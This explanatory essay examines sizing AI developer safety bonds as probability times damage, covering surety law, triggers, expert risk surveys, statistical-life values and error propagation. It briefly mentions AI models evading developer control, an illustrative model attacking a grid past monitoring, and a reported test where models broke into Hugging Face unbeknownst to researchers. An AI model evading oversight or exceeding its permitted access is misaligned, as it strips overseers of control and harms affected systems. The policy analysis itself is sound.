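# Sizing a safety bond to expected harm: probability times damage instead of the full catastrophic loss

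## What an expected-harm stake is and why it is proposed

A safety bond is money that someone hands over before starting a risky activity and gets back only if the activity goes as promised. Governments used such bonds long before AI safety became a concern. In the United States, the Miller Act of 1935 requires contractors on federal construction projects to secure a performance bond, which guarantees that they will do the work as agreed. A specialised firm, called a surety, often backs the guarantee, and the contractor usually pays one to five percent of the bond's amount for this, according to *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992). Deposits on drinks containers work the same way on a smaller scale.

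Some writers on AI policy now want the developer of a dangerous AI system to put up money similarly. One way to set the amount is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by what it would cost.

### Who posts, who holds, and what triggers the loss

The stake, or bond, is the money itself, and S is its size. The obvious party to post it is the developer, the company that trains the AI system. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that developers alone should be responsible for catastrophic risks, largely because they can reduce those risks more cheaply than anyone else. A regulator could also require a stake from the deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own product. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own over many steps, could in principle post a stake too if it controlled funds, though the prospect of losing the money would influence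 it only if it had some use for it.

The party that posts the stake should not hold it. For polluters, Costanza and Cornwell would put the money in an interest-bearing escrow account (one controlled by a third party), run by either the environmental regulator or a new independent agency. For AI, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, suggests an account with an independent custodian or a separate legal entity that exists only to hold the money. Either way, the developer cannot take the money back until it has deployed its system safely.

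The trigger is the event that makes the poster lose its stake. An outcome trigger fires only if the catastrophe itself happens. A conduct trigger fires on a violation, such as deploying a system without certification, or on a near miss, which is a small, compensable harm that shows a much larger one was possible. Some proposals combine the two. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows from nuclear power law and would hold developers liable for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses".

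### Two billion dollars against a trillion

Two inputs fix the size of the stake. The probability that the system causes a catastrophe within a stated period is p, and the cost of that catastrophe in dollars is D. Their product is the expected harm, the average loss over many repetitions of the same gamble. An expected-harm stake is a stake of exactly that size:

S = p × D

Suppose a developer's system has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The developer posts 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. The figures come from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), which uses them to calculate a damages award after a near miss. In that example, the 0.2% applies to a single deployment. Treating it as an annual chance means the stake comes up for renewal every year, when the probability is reassessed. Weil chose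 the numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, not to estimate the risk from any real system.

The stake is only one five-hundredth of the damage because no company has $1 trillion to lock in an account. Otherwise, a bond for the full loss, with S equal to D, would be the more natural choice. For the worst disasters, D is larger still. Tan's model calls for collateral of twice the cost of global ruin, and Tan concedes that no private party or government could post that much.

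Leaving the money with the developer and suing afterwards does not solve this problem. Economists call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as he would treat one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most he can lose. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely. For catastrophic AI, the gap between assets and harm is wider. Weil points out that a court award for the whole loss would either bankrupt the developer or come after a disaster so disruptive that the legal system no longer worked. Trout adds that governments are judgment-proof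 too when the risk is existential.

There is also a theoretical case, apart from affordability, for requiring less than the full loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, models a state that admits people to a dangerous activity only if they own a minimum amount. A higher minimum keeps out people who would take too little care because they have little to lose, but it also keeps out some people whose gain from the activity exceeds the expected harm. Shavell proves that the best minimum is always below the full harm. People who own nearly that much already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them achieves almost nothing and loses the benefits of their activity. How far below the full harm the minimum should be depends on the distribution of wealth and gains, and the model does not show that it should equal p × D.

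### The appeal of multiplying

So the reasons for choosing p × D must be other ones. One is that the stake changes with the risk. A developer that could show its system to be half as dangerous would post $1 billion instead of $2 billion, which gives it a reason to do the safety work and document it. Another is that a large technology company might conceivably raise $2 billion.

The formula p × D also gives the price of complete insurance, provided the insurer adds nothing for its own costs and profit. Shavell's 2005 article describes a person with assets of $100,000 who runs a 1% risk of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance he expects to pay only $1,000, which is 1% of his assets. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, an insurer that adds nothing charges him $5,000. Cover for the full million would cost $10,000, which equals the expected harm.

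An expected-harm stake is also the right size for a tax on risk. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the developer's business, so the developer has too little reason to count their losses. The textbook remedy is to make it pay for them. A developer that must pay $2 billion a year to run its system will run it only if doing so is worth more than that. A society content to judge risks by their average would want the developer to make this comparison. Trout proposes something close to this. Every developer above a certain threshold of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, and experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risk. He says the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, the economists' name for a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. Weil is doubtful about taxing AI risk at all. He argues that it is fairly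 easy to put a number on the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, but not on how much any particular act by an AI laboratory contributes to the risk.

Both comparisons have an important flaw, because the developer gets a stake back but not a premium or a tax. The insurance comparison also fails because a single developer's stake isn't pooled with others. A $10,000 premium buys $1,000,000 of cover only because the insurer collects from many customers and few of them have accidents. If 500 developers each paid $2 billion and one of them caused a catastrophe, the pot would hold $1 trillion, but a single developer's stake provides only $2 billion.

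### Paying victims, deterring the developer, screening out the unsafe

A stake can serve three purposes, and p × D does not suit them all equally well. In his 2005 article, Shavell separates compensation from incentives because requiring people to have assets may help victims collect, but that is a different rationale from improving the behaviour of people who might harm them.

The expected-harm stake fails as compensation. A $2 billion stake would cover 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, so someone who had lost $100,000 would receive $200. A larger estimate of the damage would not help, because doubling D also doubles the stake, and the share covered is always p. A safer system has a smaller p, so its victims would recover a smaller fraction of their losses. In *Ecologic*, a study of bonds for uncertain environmental risks, Kysar (2010) describes Colorado's Summitville mine, where cleaning up contaminated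 water and land cost more than $150 million and the operator had posted about $5 million. The operator and its parent went bankrupt and left the site to the state. Kysar treats this as a failure of bonding, although the bond covered about 3% of the cost, many times the 0.2% that the expected-harm stake would cover.

If p × D has a justification, then, it must lie in deterrence or in screening.

A stake deters a developer from breaking a rule when the developer stands to lose more than G, the gain from defection. G is what the developer earns by breaking the rule, such as the months of sales it wins by skipping a safety certificate, and it does not appear in the formula p × D. Kysar gives an example from Indonesia, where the government required logging companies to post a bond for each hectare but set it at a fraction of the cost of replanting. Many companies forfeited the bond instead of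 restoring the forest because forfeiting was cheaper, whatever the ecological value of the land. Similarly, $2 billion might far exceed G for one AI developer and fall far short of it for another, because G depends on the market and the competition, while p × D depends on the hazard.

Deterrence also depends on accurate enforcement. A violator may escape notice, and a careful developer may lose its stake through an inspector's mistake. The detection gap is the chance that a violator forfeits its stake minus the chance that a compliant developer forfeits in error. If the gap is narrow, even a large stake gives a developer little reason to comply.

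Screening aims to keep a system off the market until its developer can show that it is safe, before anything has gone wrong. Costanza and Cornwell put the burden of proof on the party that stands to profit, which recovers its money only by demonstrating that the harm did not occur or would be smaller than feared. They anticipate the objection that bonds favour large firms and reply that this is the desired effect, because a business that cannot carry the financial responsibility should not pass the risk on to the public. That reply is inadequate for AI, because a developer rich enough to post $2 billion of its own cash may still be reckless.

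A bond could test a developer's safety rather than its wealth if an outside party had its own money at risk. Kysar favours surety bonds partly for this reason. A surety would set its price by the firm's record and by the likelihood and severity of harm, so a developer with poor evidence of safety would pay more or find no backer. Weil makes a similar suggestion for liability insurance: a developer could not deploy unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or its investors to supply enough capital to cover itself. It is unclear whether sureties could judge the risk of a frontier AI system. Kysar acknowledges that where causes and effects are hard to predict, surety firms may ask for a higher premium, demand heavy collateral or refuse outright. He takes refusal as evidence that the potential harm is large compared with the benefit, though a surety might equally refuse because it could not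 judge the risk.

### A deposit of $2 billion and a charge of $2 billion

A proposal to make a developer "put up $2 billion" can mean either a non-refundable charge of $2 billion a year or a refundable deposit of $2 billion, which the developer gets back at the end of the year unless the trigger has fired.

The charge costs $2 billion. The deposit has two costs, the expected forfeiture and the carrying cost. The expected forfeiture depends on the trigger. With an outcome trigger, the developer loses the deposit only in the one year out of 500 when the catastrophe happens, so it loses on average 0.2% of $2 billion, or $4 million a year. The carrying cost is the difference between what the developer could have earned by investing the money elsewhere and the interest it earns on the deposit. Each percentage point of difference costs $20 million a year. If the difference is one point, the deposit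 costs about $24 million a year in total, a little over one percent of the charge.

Costanza and Cornwell count this gentleness as a virtue because polluters are "not charged in any final way" for harm that may never occur. They think the difference between the interest and the forgone return would be minimal on average. Kysar argues more carefully that a tax applies at the moment of the activity, so the regulator has to predict the long-run harm correctly in advance, and too high a guess discourages worthwhile activities. A bad guess matters less with a deposit because the regulator can refund the money as the uncertainty clears.

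But all three assume a bond large enough to cover the worst case, and their argument does not carry over to a smaller one. If the developer could post a full-loss bond of $1 trillion, its expected forfeiture under an outcome trigger would be 0.2% of that, or $2 billion a year. This equals the charge, so the refund would not weaken the developer's incentives. An expected-harm stake is already scaled down by the 0.2%, and an outcome trigger applies that probability again to whether the developer loses the money.

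## Estimating the two inputs: the probability of catastrophe and its dollar cost

A regulator setting a real stake would need its own values for p and D, because Weil's are illustrative. It would first have to define "catastrophe," since the probability depends on which events count as one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Two American states have already defined catastrophic AI harm in law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, the harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model must also have contributed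 to the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally used a different threshold. The version signed in December 2025 set it at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's wording. The bill text from the New York State Senate also excludes any loss in the value of shares. A stake would need the same exclusion, because a large company can lose $1 billion of market value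 in a day of ordinary trading.

Legislators wrote these definitions for disclosure rules, and sizing a bond requires more detail. The definitions refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" without quantifying it. The $1 billion is also only a minimum, so it covers both a cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of equipment and an engineered pandemic that costs $10 trillion. Multiplying the probability of any event above the minimum by the cost of the worst one would greatly overstate the expected harm, since the smaller events are surely more common. A regulator has to multiply that probability by the average cost of the events above the minimum, or else define a narrower event and estimate both inputs for it.

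Researchers who estimate the probability of AI catastrophes mostly study larger events. Some consider a million deaths, others the death of a tenth of humanity, and the best-known surveys ask about extinction. An estimate for one of these events can't be used for another.

### Per year, per release, or per developer

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a 2026 paper, collects AI researchers' public estimates of extinction risk, which show why an estimate needs a time period. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk above 10% in the next decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% but gave no period in the statement the paper cites. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's figure comes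 to a little over 1% a year and Williams's to about 33%. Irving's comes to 6.7% a year if he meant a decade and 0.7% if he meant a century.

A year is a convenient period for a stake that is renewed annually. The regulator could instead estimate the probability per deployment, as Weil does in the example behind the running case, but then the total depends on how often a company deploys. Anthropic published system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) for three models between February and April 2026, all cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If each release carried a separate 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the three together would carry about 0.6%.

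Counting deployments also misses harm that a system does before release. According to a Bloomberg article relayed by the Greek news site Insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A yearly figure for everything a developer trains, tests and sells would cover harm before release, but the developer would learn less about which of its models is raising the stake.

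The probability p can measure either the total risk or only the risk that one developer adds. Suppose two companies sell models that would give a terrorist the same help in making a pathogen, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses such help to start a pandemic. Removing either model from the market wouldn't change that chance, because the terrorist would use the other. If p is the added risk, it is zero for each company, and neither posts a bond. If p is the total risk, each company posts a bond for the full 1%, and the same danger is counted twice. Splitting the 1% between them avoids both problems, but the split is a convention and doesn't measure either company's effect on the risk.

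SB 53 partly addresses this problem by disregarding information that the public could get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook in its defense, but not a rival's chatbot.

### Asking experts

The usual estimates of the probability of extinction come from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on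 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The latest round of the survey was published in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

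A regulator that gave every respondent equal credence would use the mean rather than the median, because expected harm is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. With the 2023 answers, the mean would produce a stake more than three times as large as the median would. But the mean also gives a lot of influence to the minority who answer 80% or 90%.

The sample is a weakness too. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that staff at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which the survey draws its names. A different audience can give a very different answer. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, though the question was slightly different.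 The organisers attributed much of the difference to self-selection.

The wording of survey questions also affects the estimates. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked about the long-run effect of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and respondents put a median of 5% and a mean of only 9% on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection effects and framing effects among the known limits of expert surveys.

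Estimates for smaller catastrophes are harder to find. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, counting an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

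This event is much closer to the $1 trillion harm of the running case than extinction is. However, the 24 risks include competitive dynamics, false information and the centralisation of power, which would be hard to trace to a single incident or developer. A regulator also cannot combine the categories as if they were independent, because one AI-assisted cyberattack could easily fall under several of them. If they were independent, 18 separate chances of 10% would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely by 2030.

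The Forecasting Research Institute puts precise questions to AI experts, the public and experienced forecasters, and later checks who was right. Its "superforecasters" have an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Insider.gr reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. Experts and superforecasters have disagreed widely on questions like this. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. I would not rely on either group's estimate alone. The experts know the technology better, but some may have entered the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years,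 and no one has a track record on extinction.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the answers clustered around 10%. The models learned from text that discusses these surveys, so they are probably repeating the polls, and their agreement gives a regulator little additional evidence.

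### Building p from steps

Survey answers come without reasons and concern AI in general, but the regulator needs a figure for one company's systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he added, "nobody knows how to estimate it".

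An event tree at least shows the reasoning behind an estimate. The analyst breaks a catastrophe into steps, estimates the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies the results. Nuclear engineers have long assessed reactors this way.

Weil sketches a way to estimate expected harm from AI in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. For each route to catastrophe, one set of evaluations would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it, and another would estimate the probability that a capable system would do so. Weil calls the sum of expected harm over all the routes a lower bound, because evaluators may have missed some.

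The 0.2% in the running case could be the product of three probabilities, which are invented here for illustration. Evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a developer's new model can attack a national power grid. If it can, there is a 10% chance that it attempts an attack within the year, on its own or at a user's request. If it tries, there is a 10% chance that the attack gets past the developer's monitoring and the grid's defences and does $1 trillion of damage.

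0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The developer can see from this where its effort would pay. Better monitoring that halves the last number also halves p.

The last number is also the hardest to estimate. Evaluations provide some information about the model but very little about how well the grid would hold up, so the analyst has to go back to experts, though their question is narrower than whether AI will end humanity. The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the earlier steps. A model good enough to plan the attack is probably better than average at evading monitoring, so using the average failure rate for monitoring will make p too small.

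Weil wants evaluators to ignore the fact that an accident has since happened, because a court has to judge the developer on what it could have known when it trained or deployed the system. A regulator renewing a yearly stake should instead use everything it has learned, including from near misses. Weil observes that a near miss is evidence that the system was misaligned or open to misuse, but that it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it.

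### When the developer's answer is "low"

Developers hold most of the information that would go into an event tree. Both state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Some companies also publish longer documents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites two risk reports from Anthropic, one from February 2026 and a redacted one from August 2026.

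Neither law requires a probability, and developers often give only a word such as "low", which can't be multiplied by a damage estimate. One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and for the same damage estimate their bonds would differ by a factor of a thousand. A regulator could require a number or a range, or publish a scale that assigns a range to each word before developers write their reports.

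Companies have reasons to resist giving a number. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and a number is easier to prove false than a vague word. Once the size of the bond depends on the estimate, the developer also gains financially from a low one.

Heads of AI companies are more forthcoming about the risk from the field as a whole. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 25%. This is consistent with a "low" risk for one Anthropic model, because Amodei's figure covers every developer and many models that don't exist yet.

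### From a century to one developer's year

To use a figure for the whole field, the regulator has to cut it down to one developer and one year. Take the 5% median from the 2023 survey. The question as quoted above had no deadline, so suppose the respondents were thinking of the next 100 years. Let h be the chance of catastrophe in any one year, the same in every year. The chance of getting through the whole century is then (1 − h)^100, and this has to equal 95%, so

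h = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05% a year. Dividing 5% by 100 gives almost the same answer, because the probabilities are small. (The shortcut fails for large ones. Williams's 70% over three years would come to 23% a year by division, against the correct 33%.) If five developers share the risk equally, each accounts for about 0.01% a year, or one chance in 10,000.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful. The risk is unlikely to be constant, since it depends on systems that developers have not yet built. In the 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outdoing humans at every task was 2042. If the whole 5% fell within one twenty-year period, the risk would be about 0.26% a year during that period and zero in the other eighty years. Each developer's share during the period would be 0.05% a year, five times the figure above.

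Equal shares are doubtful too, because the company with the most capable systems presumably contributes more to the risk than the one in fifth place. Friedman, who wants AI companies to cover each other's unpaid catastrophe damages, would set each company's share with a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. A regulator could weight p the same way, though these factors measure scale, and a large developer may be careful.

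The calculation also assumes that five developers account for all the risk, which leaves out governments, smaller companies and anyone who modifies a freely available model. If a sixth developer entered the market, each company's share would fall from 0.01% to about 0.008% even if none of them had become safer.

The same method turns the other estimates into yearly figures:

| Estimate | Event | Period | All developers, per year | One of five, per year |
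|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.04% | 0.008% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years (assumed) | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Median AI researcher, 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years (assumed) | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 1% | Over 0.2% |
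| Delphi panel, for each of 18 risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | 5 years | Over 2% | Over 0.4% |

Hubinger's figure is almost exactly the 0.2% used in the running case, but he was talking about extinction. A $1 trillion disaster should be more likely than extinction, so anyone who agrees with him should think 0.2% is too low. Someone who agrees with the median researcher could consistently accept 0.2% if they think a $1 trillion disaster is about ten or twenty times as likely as extinction or disempowerment.

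### A billion, a trillion, 82 quadrillion

The smallest of three useful scales for D is the statutory threshold of $1 billion. The middle one is $1 trillion, for which Friedman gives two comparisons. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A $1 trillion disaster would therefore equal eight Katrinas, or one-sixteenth of the pandemic's cost to the United States. Losses of this order have happened, and economists know roughly how to add up the destroyed property, lost output, medical care and deaths.

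US agencies use the value of a statistical life to count deaths in dollars. It comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, or from the extra wages they want for dangerous work, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

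Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes fines for dangerous AI development, lists the values that three US agencies place on a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency uses $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which the site puts at about $10 million today. The Federal Emergency Management Agency uses $12.5 million and the Department of Transportation $13.7 million. The site rounds to $10 million. At that value, the $1 trillion loss in the running case equals 100,000 deaths with no property damage.

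The site's estimate for extinction is $82 quadrillion, which is $10 million times the 8.2 billion people alive in April 2025. The estimate is 82,000 times the D of the running case.

There is a reasonable case for using the value of a statistical life in p × D even when the catastrophe is extinction, because the calculation never requires anyone to price certain death. If the chance of extinction is 0.01% a year, each person faces a small risk of the kind this value describes, and a value of $10 million implies that each would pay $1,000 a year to be rid of it. The main objection is that this stretches a value for small risks to cover certain death. Someone who would pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk would not pay $10 million to escape certain death, because hardly anyone has $10 million, and most people would not accept any sum to die.

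But the $10 million reflects what Americans can afford, and many people in the world could not spare $1,000 a year. A worldwide average based on what people would actually pay would be much lower. A regulator that used it would count the deaths of poor people as smaller losses, which many would find unacceptable.

Other considerations raise D. The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay to protect themselves while everyone else carries on as before. It leaves out what they would pay to protect their children, their communities and everything else they hoped to leave behind, all of which would also be lost in an extinction. Counting the people who would otherwise be born in the future raises D further.

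The AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so multiplying its 5% or 10% by $82 quadrillion counts people who survive under the control of machines as though they had died. No agency has a standard price for permanent disempowerment.

The choice between these scales matters more than any refinement within them. By the site's arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected harm of $82 billion, 41 times the $2 billion in the running case. If a regulator included extinction in its event tree, that route would outweigh all the others, even at a probability too small for any evaluation to detect. The running case leaves extinction out, which amounts to setting its probability at zero.

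## How error in a tiny probability carries into the stake

Because the stake is probability times damage, an error in either one changes the stake by the same factor. If the true yearly probability in the running case is 2% instead of 0.2%, the developer should post $20 billion but has posted only $2 billion. If the true probability is 0.02%, it has posted ten times too much. Errors of this size are common. For extinction alone, published estimates imply a yearly risk of 0.001% to 0.2% for one of five developers, a 200-fold range.

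Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log S = log p + log D

On a base-10 log scale, a tenfold error is one unit, and the errors in p and D add. If both inputs are ten times too low, the stake is a hundred times too low, but if one is ten times too low and the other ten times too high, the errors happen to cancel. For unrelated errors, the usual rule is to add the squares and take the square root. Two inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of ten give a stake uncertain by a factor of about 26, because √(1² + 1²) is 1.41 and 10^1.41 is about 26.

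The larger error dominates this sum. If p is uncertain by a factor of ten and D by a factor of two, the stake is uncertain by a factor of 11, and a perfect damage estimate would only reduce that to 10. A regulator with little money for analysis should spend it on the input it knows less well, which is p once it has defined the catastrophe as a $1 trillion loss.

### The middle estimate is too low

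Suppose the regulator consults two assessors and trusts them equally. One puts p at 0.02% and the other at 2%. If the first is right, the expected harm is $200 million, and if the second is right, it is $20 billion. At even odds between them, the expected harm is $10.1 billion. The formula should therefore use the plain average of the two estimates, 1.01%, which is also the regulator's own probability of a catastrophe, given that it does not know which assessor to believe. People tend to think about small probabilities in powers of ten, and the midpoint on that scale is 0.2%, which gives only the familiar $2 billion.

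The same thing happens when the uncertainty is a smooth spread. A common way to describe an estimate that might be wrong by some multiple is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Its mean is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten either way, σ is ln 10, or 2.30, and the mean is about 14 times the median. If it is a factor of three, the mean is 1.8 times the median. The mean is higher because the misses are lopsided. Someone who says 0.2% when the truth is ten times higher is off by 1.8 percentage points, and someone who says it when the truth is ten times lower is off by only 0.18.

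Fourteen times the 0.2% median gives a mean of 2.8%, but the lognormal has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 1. When the uncertainty is a factor of ten, about 0.35% of the distribution lies above 1, some of it far above. If a regulator counts each of these values as exactly 1, the mean falls to 2.2%. When the uncertainty is wider, the mean depends almost entirely on this cap. The median is 0.2% in every row below.

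| One standard deviation | Mean of p, no cap | Mean of p, capped at 1 | Stake on $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 0.37% | 0.37% | $3.7 billion |
| A factor of 10 | 2.8% | 2.2% | $22 billion |
| A factor of 30 | 65% | 7.1% | $71 billion |
| A factor of 100 | Over 8,000% | 13% | $134 billion |

If the uncertainty kept growing, the capped mean would approach 50%. At that point the regulator in effect believes that the catastrophe is either nearly impossible or nearly certain, and considers the two equally likely.

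A developer can shrink its stake without making its system any safer by producing better evidence. Narrowing the uncertainty from a factor of ten to a factor of three, with the same median, cuts the stake from $22 billion to $3.7 billion. This is a useful incentive if the evidence is honest. But the stake depends heavily on the far end of the curve, which no data describe. In the factor-of-ten row, about two-thirds of the 2.2% comes from the one case in 22 in which p is above 10%. The lognormal shape was also chosen for convenience, and a different shape with the same middle could produce a very different stake.

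Multiplying the two means also assumes that p and D are unrelated, which is doubtful. A more capable system is probably both more likely to cause a disaster and likely to cause a worse one. Suppose the system is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.1% chance of a $0.5 trillion loss, or strong, with a 0.3% chance of a $1.5 trillion loss. The average p is 0.2% and the average D is $1 trillion, as in the running case. Multiplying these averages gives $2 billion, but the expected harm is $2.5 billion.

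### A claim of one in a billion

An assessment can also be wrong in ways that its own range does not cover. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

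P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, and the case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. At D = $1 trillion, the stake rises from $1,000 to about $1 million.

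Nearly all of the second stake covers the possibility that the report is mistaken. Refining the report's calculation until it gave one in a trillion would lower the stake by less than $1,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist speaking at Oxford had put the odds of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far higher than that.

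The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Hospitals make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though mistakes there can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

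They sort such flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a model failure. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An event tree for an AI system could fail the same way if the analysts overlooked a route to disaster. Wrongly believing that a system behaves in deployment as it does in testing would be a failure of theory. If the tree has three steps, each with a 5% chance of a serious mistake, it has about a 14% chance of containing at least one.

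Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. A 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, took around 30 steps to put the yearly risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but until then nobody knew that the flaw was harmless.

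Extra uncertainty almost always raises a claimed probability of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. It could raise or lower the 0.2% of the running case. If there is a 10% chance that the event tree is flawed, and the true probability would then be 5%, p rises to 0.68% and the stake to $6.8 billion. If the true probability would then be 0.05%, p falls slightly. The direction depends on what the regulator thinks the true probability would be if the assessment were flawed, and developers have more reason to hide high risks than low ones.

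Another worry is that the same argument would give us reason to fear dropping a pencil, because no one can be perfectly sure that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the argument to themselves. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the probability is still about one in ten million and the stake about $100,000.

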